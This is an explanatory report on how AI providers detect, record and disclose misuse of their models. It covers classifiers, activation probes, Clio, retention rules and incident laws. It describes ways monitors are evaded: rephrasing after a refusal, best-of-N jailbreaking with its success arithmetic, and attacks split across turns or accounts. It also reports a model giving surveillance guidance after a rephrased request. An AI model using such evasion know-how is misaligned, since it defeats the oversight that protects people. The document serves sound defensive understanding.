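# How misuse of general-purpose AI models is monitored and reported by providers and authorities

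## What counts as misuse, and who is in a position to see it?

Misuse monitoring is how AI companies find people who use their models to hack, defraud, spy on, threaten or abuse others, and decide how to respond. The companies watch the traffic on their services, store some of it, close accounts, and share some of what they learn with the public, the police, other companies or governments. Almost all of this was voluntary when the first public reports appeared in February 2024. Since then, the European Union and California have begun to require reports of certain serious events.

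A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, gives a legal definition that excludes models still in research or prototyping. A provider is the company that develops such a model and offers it to others. The providers of the best-known models are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

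Misuse of a general-purpose model is hard to recognise because the model can help a fraudster by doing exactly what it does for an honest customer, such as translating, writing code or drafting letters. A single request for a friendly message in good Japanese does not show whether the user intends fraud.

### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm or to break the provider's rules, as in dating fraud. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, along with others that posed as law firms and US officials. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes finding a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. In this kind of fraud, the model can work as designed, writing warm, fluent messages that a person uses to take a victim's money.

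A malfunction is a fault or an unwanted action of the model itself. For example, an office worker might ask an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, to clear out some old files, and the agent might delete the current accounts as well. The worker meant no harm, and banning them would not fix the problem. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk. Investigators need to find out who the user is and what else they are doing in a case of misuse, and why the model acted as it did in a malfunction.

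Some cases involve both a user's intent to misuse a model and a failure of its safeguards. Anthropic describes a user, apparently tied to a Chinese municipal security service, who asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. Anthropic acknowledged that its protections had not worked consistently. A reporting form that allowed only one cause would omit either the user's intent or the safeguard failure.

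Providers set their own definitions of misuse, which cover more than crime. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar threats, weapons development, malicious hacking and fraud, but also academic dishonesty, real-money gambling, political campaigning and the training of rival models on OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic likewise lists illicit training on Claude's outputs, known as distillation, among its seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse. OpenAI can permit some uses it otherwise prohibits. An intelligence agency, for example, needs the company's approval for work that would otherwise break the rules. EU law defines misuse more broadly still, with "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covering any use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, whether or not the person means harm.

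Two providers' totals of banned accounts therefore do not count the same thing, and one provider's total can move because its rules have moved.

### Five routes to a model

Whether anyone can spot the dating fraud depends a good deal on how the fraudster reaches the model.

Misuse is most visible to a provider on its own app or website, where conversations run through its systems under an account. The provider can examine the text together with the account's other activity. OpenAI runs automated checks on its services and lets staff review flagged content, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Users can still disguise their location with a virtual private network. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese influence campaigns whose operators used these networks to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI does not offer its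 models in China.

Developers mostly use the programming interface, or API, through which their own software sends requests directly to the model. The provider can see each request and answer as it passes, though under some customers' contracts it stores neither afterwards. OpenAI once controlled API access by requiring developers to register their applications. It dropped that requirement on 9 November 2022 and announced that it would instead monitor for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. Such monitoring relies on what the provider can infer about a user from the account, and that inference is sometimes wrong. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a victim's API key, the password that identifies a customer's software. They used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and their traffic appeared to come from the victim.

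Many people use AI models only through another company's product, such as a shop's assistant or a writing tool, whose maker passes their words to a model through the API. EU law calls the maker a downstream provider. The maker knows its customer and can read the conversation, but the model's provider receives the text under the maker's account and may not know who typed it. Since November, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, which restores some of the approval-based control it gave up in 2022. An ordinary app with a built-in AI feature does not need this approval.

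Misuse is also harder for a model's developer to see when a cloud company resells the model. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres, which appeals to business customers partly because the developer is not involved. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS's service team operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer then has no access to logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft likewise says that, for the OpenAI models it sells, OpenAI cannot see the prompts and answers, and that only authorised Microsoft employees may read flagged content.

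These arrangements can change quickly. Under the April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the rules for Amazon's model service, all checks were automatic, Amazon stored no prompts or answers, and developers could receive at most anonymised scores. In June Amazon launched Claude Fable 5 on terms that gave Anthropic access to customers' data to look for misuse. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher whose critique InfoQ (2026) reported, objected that the whole value of the service lay in Amazon's neutral position between customers and model companies, and that Amazon had thrown this away. Under the version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in place by November, Amazon keeps all Claude Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, its own staff may read what the automated checks flag, and none of the retained text goes to Anthropic. This gives customers confidentiality, but Anthropic,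 which knows the model best and has a team that tracks its abusers, must rely on Amazon to notice them.

On the last route, no company is in a position to see misuse. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines. Only the person running the copy, or someone with access to those machines, sees the conversation, and there is no account to close. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably an independent consultant, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the finished platform kept working because it ran on local models.

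OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations favours locally run Chinese open-weight models, but it could not determine why the operators it caught had used ChatGPT instead. Published cases come from misuse that passes through a provider's servers, and providers cannot tell how much takes place elsewhere.

A provider also doesn't see the whole of an operation that passes through its servers. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers combine models with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different models at different stages. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered among cloud companies, downstream developers and others. It adds that some harms come to light only when the people affected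 report them. In the dating fraud, the victim sees the messages and the loss but probably not the model, while the provider sees the model's use but probably not the loss.

### From detection to disclosure

What a provider does about misuse breaks down into five steps:

1. Detect. An automated system flags a message or an account, or a tip arrives from a user, a partner company or a public source.
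2. Record. The provider keeps the conversation and the account details long enough for somebody to examine them.
3. Investigate. Staff work out what the person was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they also judge who is behind it, which the trade calls attribution.
4. Act on the account. The provider warns the user, limits what the account can do or closes it. OpenAI lets users appeal.
5. Disclose. The provider tells somebody outside the company.

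Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists slightly different steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Strengthen" means using the findings to improve detection tools, policies and safeguards. Recording is not a separate step, but it should be, because investigators cannot return to conversations that were not saved.

The steps do not always run in order within one company. In the first published cases, Microsoft noticed activity on infrastructure it already associated with known hacking groups and passed the information to OpenAI, which detected the misuse through that disclosure (Microsoft, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, 2024).

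Disclosure itself takes several forms, which differ in who receives the information and who decides to send it.

| Form | Sender and recipient | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Public threat report | Provider to everyone | The provider thinks a case worth publishing |
| Police referral | Provider to the police, without a prior order | The provider judges that a user may endanger someone |
| Confidential warning | Provider to other companies | The same people may be using other services |
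| Statutory incident report | Provider to an authority named in law | An event meets a legal definition |
| Government advisory | Authority to the public or an industry | The authority wants others to defend themselves against a threat |

One case can lead to several responses. Anthropic shared intelligence from its latest cases with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, and also published a selection of the cases. In 2024, Microsoft committed to notifying any other AI company whose service it saw a hostile group using, and to sharing enough data for that company to check the finding itself. OpenAI sends reports of child sexual abuse material to a dedicated body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company can revoke a user's access when it detects that they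 may be planning violence; telling the police is a separate decision.

Outsiders can normally read only public threat reports and advisories. A provider that publishes little may still be sending a lot of information to the police or its competitors, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether it is.

### How the practice developed

OpenAI and Microsoft published the first of these reports together on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the accounts of five state-linked groups, two associated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had asked for help with routine tasks such as translating technical papers, finding errors in code, reading up on satellite communications and drafting text for deceptive emails. OpenAI judged that its models gave hackers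 only limited, incremental help, and Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) found that the covert propaganda campaigns it covered had gained no significant audience through OpenAI's services. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) counted more than 20 operations disrupted since the start of the year. A year later, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. These figures count only what OpenAI caught and do not measure how much misuse there was.

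Google published an analysis in January 2025 and has updated it several times, most recently in May 2026 with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026.

The findings grew more serious over these two and a half years. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that used AI to alter its own behaviour while running. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the espionage group's methods spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the hacking operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic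 chose those cases because they were notable and new, so they are good evidence of what attackers can now do, but not of how often they do it.

Legal duties took effect while this voluntary practice was still developing. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the EU issued a code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025 and guidelines on 18 July. The AI Act's rules for these models began to apply that August. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models create, and the European Commission includes reporting serious incidents in that duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the duty to assess and reduce risks clearly covers misuse, since the code lists help with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks to be managed. The same paper identifies a weakness, which is that people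 who misuse a model do so on purpose and try not to be noticed.

California's law took effect at the start of 2026, and New York has since adopted its central term, "critical safety incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers death or injury after the theft or alteration of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after loss of control over a model, and certain cases of a model deceiving its own developer. A dating fraud fits none of these categories, so under California's law the provider decides whether to tell anyone outside the company.

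## How do providers find misuse among so many conversations?

Providers can report only the misuse they find, and users send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Providers therefore check traffic in stages. Quick checks that use little computing power run on everything and pass a small, more suspicious share to slower checks, and people read very little of the traffic.

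### Lists of known material

The cheapest check compares new material with a list of files already known to be illegal. OpenAI uses hash-matching, in which software reduces a file to a short fingerprint and looks for it among the fingerprints of those files. The technique is best known for finding images of child sexual abuse. It costs almost nothing to run and seldom flags a file wrongly, because a match means that somebody has already examined and catalogued that file. For the same reason, it can't find new images or newly written text.

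OpenAI also uses blocklists, which work similarly for things like forbidden words or web addresses. They are easy to run, but misuse can easily get past them. Tamkin and colleagues describe networks of abusive accounts whose requests would have passed simple text matching. Blocklists also don't help detect affectionate letters written for dating fraud.

### Classifiers and probes

A classifier can score text that nobody has seen before. Staff label thousands of examples as acceptable or unacceptable, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. The provider then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent users. Every classifier has two error rates: the share of misuse it misses and the share of harmless material it wrongly flags. Classifiers are fast enough to run on every message but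 slow to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers the rules from the labelled examples alone, so new rules require retraining.

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original version used one classifier for the user's question and another for the answer. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which limited its use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless alone but dangerous alongside the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design over 695,000 attempts and two in the new one over 226,000. That is less than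 half the rate, though a rate based on two cases is imprecise. The new classifier also needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced.

Anthropic used a probe to reduce the computation needed to detect harmful content. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has processed so far. A probe is a small formula trained to recognise patterns in the activations that go with harmful content. It adds very little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. However, activations differ between models, so a provider has to train new probes for each one.

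In Anthropic's finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it silently on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth of the computing that the single classifier had needed. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

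The paper compares that 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. However, the version of the older design that Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from retraining or new thresholds rather than from the probe. The 0.05% is also not strictly a false-alarm rate, since it includes any real weapons requests, but these are presumably so rare that nearly all the flagged requests were harmless.

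Hacking is harder to detect because legitimate security work looks so much like an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes at Google DeepMind with full language models instructed to look for hacking requests. The table gives error rates for the selected probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test material | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
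|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests that another AI had disguised | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

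The probe did about as well as the language model overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since put probes into Gemini. But a security professional was at least nine times as likely as an ordinary programmer to set off either detector. Both detectors also missed a large share of disguised requests, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

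### Reasoning models as reviewers

A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, can apply a written policy directly. OpenAI's internal version, called Safety Reasoner, receives the policy and a conversation and checks whether the conversation breaks the policy. Staff can therefore change the rules by editing the policy. But this method takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. It also sometimes runs the review in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

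OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning reviewer. In its technical report on the open-weight version, OpenAI also tested Safety Reasoner on two public collections of moderated text. It scored 82.8% and 81.3% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 79.8% and 81.0%, so the special training made little difference on these tests.

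When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it published figures for two filters that worked in sequence. A topic classifier caught 96.0% of conversations about biology, and 73.7% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. A reasoning model then checked those conversations for dangerous help. On deliberately hard examples, including some that an earlier version had missed, it caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones, and 64.7% of the examples it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to miss less.

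The monitor for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation, according to CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The test did not account for users who reword a blocked request and try again, as a determined attacker would.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how these methods now work together. In higher-risk uses, probes monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Topic classifiers also scan every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and pass what they flag to a reasoning model, which can block the answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with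 no direct connection to security.

### Why providers stack filters

The percentages above come from test sets with a far higher share of misuse than real traffic. Their meaning in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of all activity that is misuse.

Suppose a provider handles one billion conversations, of which 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, are serious misuse. A fast classifier checks every conversation, catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a lower false-alarm rate than either Google DeepMind detector had on ordinary coding requests. A slower reviewer model then checks only the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms.

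| Illustrative stage | Serious misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,500 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the reviewer model | 8,550 | about 10,000 | 46% |

With the classifier alone, more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. At five minutes per flag, people would need about 84,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewer model filters the flags first, people would need about 1,550 hours, less than one person's working year, and nearly half of what they read would be real misuse. However, 1,450 conversations involving misuse would never reach a person.

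The reviewer model could not do this by itself. If it ran on all one billion conversations with the same 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag ten million of them, and the computing would be expensive.

The arithmetic follows a general formula. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of misuse a filter catches and *f* the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, then the share of its flags that are right is

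*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the false-alarm rate *f* matters most. In this example, catching every real case would add 500 correct flags, while halving *f* would remove 500,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when they set the probe's threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

Base rates vary with the kind of misuse. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers would comply with its harassment policy even without other safeguards. Roughly one in 2,100 would not, a far higher rate than the 1 in 100,000 assumed here for serious misuse.

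The result also depends on the two filters making different mistakes. The only harmless conversations that reach the reviewer model are those the classifier wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be the most confusing ones. Both filters may flag a security teacher's questions about famous break-ins as an attack, for example. If the reviewer model wrongly kept 20% of these harmless conversations instead of 1%, 200,000 false alarms would remain and only 4% of flags would be right. If it made the same mistakes as the classifier, it would remove no false alarms.

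Shared mistakes also let more misuse through when a provider blocks any answer that either of two filters flags. If one filter misses 5% of misuse and the other misses 10%, together they would miss only 0.5% if their errors were independent, or 50 of the 10,000 cases. If the second filter missed everything the first one missed, they would let 500 through.

Some evidence suggests that providers can make their detectors' errors differ. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and cost less. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that their errors differ. At Google DeepMind, the best arrangement used a probe alone for clear cases and added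 Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% in which the probe was unsure. Its error rate was lower than that of either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

### Accounts, reviewers and tips

Providers also look at an account's combined activity over time. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set level of risk gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. Repeated attempts count against the account, even when each request falls in a grey area that the rules would normally allow. OpenAI can respond with closer monitoring, stricter refusals or a ban. It also gives its monitoring systems more context for accounts it considers high-risk.

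Filters work best against misuse that requires repeated help from the model, because they have more than the one chance they would get to catch a single damaging answer. In its 2025 analysis of biological weapons, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, which would give the filters many chances.

Account signals are weaker when many people share one account, such as when an app passes its users' messages to a model. OpenAI lets app developers attach an identifier for each user, so that it can act against one fraudster without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool, because security work can serve either attackers or defenders and its systems may flag both. Even banned accounts may not reveal much. Anthropic mapped the hacking techniques linked to 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but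 left out other banned accounts because it lacked enough detail about them.

Human reviewers come next. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's past behaviour. They decide whether the user broke the rules or might commit violence, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether it can be dismissed. Reviewers can pick up intent and nuance that automated systems miss, if the company still has the conversation. But human review is slow and intrudes on users' privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues are also concerned about the reviewers, who do repetitive work and may have to read distressing material.

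Some misuse gets past all of these checks, and the provider learns of it from a tip, as OpenAI did from Microsoft in the first published cases. Tips can reveal misuse that no filter was built to find, but a provider can't rely on getting them. OpenAI also watches social media and other outside sources for ways around its safeguards, and it invites selected researchers to report any they find in its biology protections. Anthropic has an intelligence team that looks for harm its routine systems missed.

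### Patterns that no single message shows

Much misuse looks innocent when each message is read alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a fraud aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe. The operators pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 threat report that it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Anthropic has published two methods for finding such patterns and used both, along with classifiers, in the cases it described in 2025.

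The first method, Clio, sorts large numbers of conversations into groups. A model summarises each conversation, noting features such as its topic and leaving out private details. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers and groups summaries with similar lists. A model then gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, gives an example minimum of 50 conversations. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify someone. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings, with their sizes, for an analyst to browse.

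Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, but the test did not measure how well it finds abuse. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that rate the billion conversations in the example above would cost roughly $490,000.

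When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. One such search found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them. Other searches found a network of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

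Clio also helped Anthropic check its classifiers. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning a separate model rated them. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. They had often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of a group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations. The comparison treats the separate model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that both the model and the classifiers make.

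Clio's main weakness is in detecting rare misuse. It finds patterns shared by many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single extreme case.

The second method examines one user at a time in detail. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic built it for Claude's ability to operate a computer, released in October 2024. A classifier that examines only a single request to click a button on a website can't distinguish someone testing the site from a click farm, which fakes clicks to cheat advertisers.

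In hierarchical summarisation, a model first condenses each exchange, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, in a single request and writes a report on the overall pattern, rating the potential harm and citing the exchanges that support its conclusions. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it suggests a violation, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others in case the cited ones are unrepresentative.

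Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues give no such percentages for the reports on whole patterns of use, which matter more for catching a click farm, and say only that reviewers found them highly reliable. The method can also find harms that its instructions don't specifically cover, as when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour it found in those early months was a limited amount of advertising spam.

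### Misuse in pieces

Both methods need the pieces of an operation to be in one place. OpenAI warns in its analysis for Astra that a user can do something harmful by combining individually permitted steps across several sessions, accounts, products and tools. Each step may fall below every threshold. Lowering the thresholds is not much of a solution because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, it would produce ten million false alarms.

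Even within one conversation, an attack is harder to detect when it emerges over several turns. In the Google DeepMind tests, the probe was about three times as likely to miss such an attack as a short attack request.

Misuse is also harder to find when it is spread over several accounts, because the provider first has to notice that the accounts belong together. Clio can connect accounts that make similar requests, as the search-engine spammers' accounts did. It is less likely to connect accounts that each do a different part of the job, because their conversations have little in common.

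If a dating fraudster uses one company's model to write letters and another's to make photographs, neither company can connect the two using only its own data.

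## What do providers record, who may read it, and where is there no record?

A provider can connect a fraudster's separate conversations only if it still has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all delete most text eventually. How soon depends on the type of customer, the model, and whether an automated system has flagged the conversation.

### How long providers keep conversations

On consumer services, users largely decide how long their chats are kept. OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT chat until the user deletes it, then erases it from its systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A temporary chat does not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30-day limit for deleted chats. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may also keep a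 copy without identifying details for up to five years. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks a shorter period, according to a May 2026 summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

Even if a fraudster deletes each ChatGPT or Claude chat straight away, the provider keeps it for about a month, unless something in the chat triggers an exception.

When software uses a model through the API, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic deletes API traffic within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google keeps Gemini API data for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On Google Cloud, its service for business customers, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. An investigator may therefore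 have the prompts that followed the detection but not the ones that led up to it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Flagged content | Longer if needed to prevent harm, with no fixed limit | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud |

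Anthropic's two-year retention period starts when an automated system flags a chat, whether or not a person confirms the flag. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, if every flag from the first classifier extended retention, about 99% of the chats kept longer would belong to innocent users. Anthropic may keep the scores for five years longer than the text. Once the text is deleted, the scores can still show that an account was flagged before, but nobody can check whether those flags were right.

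### Who may open a conversation

By default, no Anthropic employee can read business customers' retained conversations with the company's most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) allows a small group of approved reviewers to open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Google lets authorised employees assess flagged Gemini API content through an internal review system.

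Google may log and read suspicious prompts from Google Cloud customers on its standard online terms. By default, it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from both, at least for most of its own models. The exemption depends on the contract, not on how risky the customer's work is.

Human reviewers also read some consumer chats with Gemini. In its March 2025 privacy notice, Google (2025) said it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It stores them separately from the user's account, so they would be of limited use for tracing an offender.

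Employers may also have access to conversations. ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's business terms in May 2026 that lets workspace administrators view, export and delete members' conversations. A company could use this access to investigate an employee without OpenAI's help.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI approves these customers individually. It also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but still lets them use features that store data for other purposes.

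According to OpenAI, some features, such as file uploads, still store data even under the stricter contract. OpenAI also keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it. US law requires the company to report such material.

Under zero data retention, classifiers still check each request as it arrives and can block it, but they can't compare it with earlier requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could come from a defender, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

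Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. The new rule covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to each new version, most recently Fable 5.2 in November. Customers can still use older models without retention.

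Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each variation has a probability *q* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If a filter checks each request separately and stops 99 in 100, *q* is 1%, and an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

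Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule was a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

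OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published that month, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Under this system, the customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the problem, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal.

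Anthropic soon announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The system is due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, some eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this option.

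OpenAI reserves the right to store some data from customers that have zero data retention. It can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and store that customer's text in encrypted logs, which staff may read only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep whatever its classifiers flag and let staff read it. In both cases, OpenAI commits to notifying the customer in writing beforehand. Advance notice is reasonable if the customer's login has been stolen or one of its users is misusing the model, but it would also warn a customer that was itself responsible for the misuse.

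### Models in another company's cloud

When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company's rules determine who holds the record. Anthropic says that text retained from Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's service stays in Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud logs all traffic to the Claude Fable and Mythos models and to OpenAI's recent GPT models, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer can run automated checks on these logs, but some customers can get an exemption if the developer approves.

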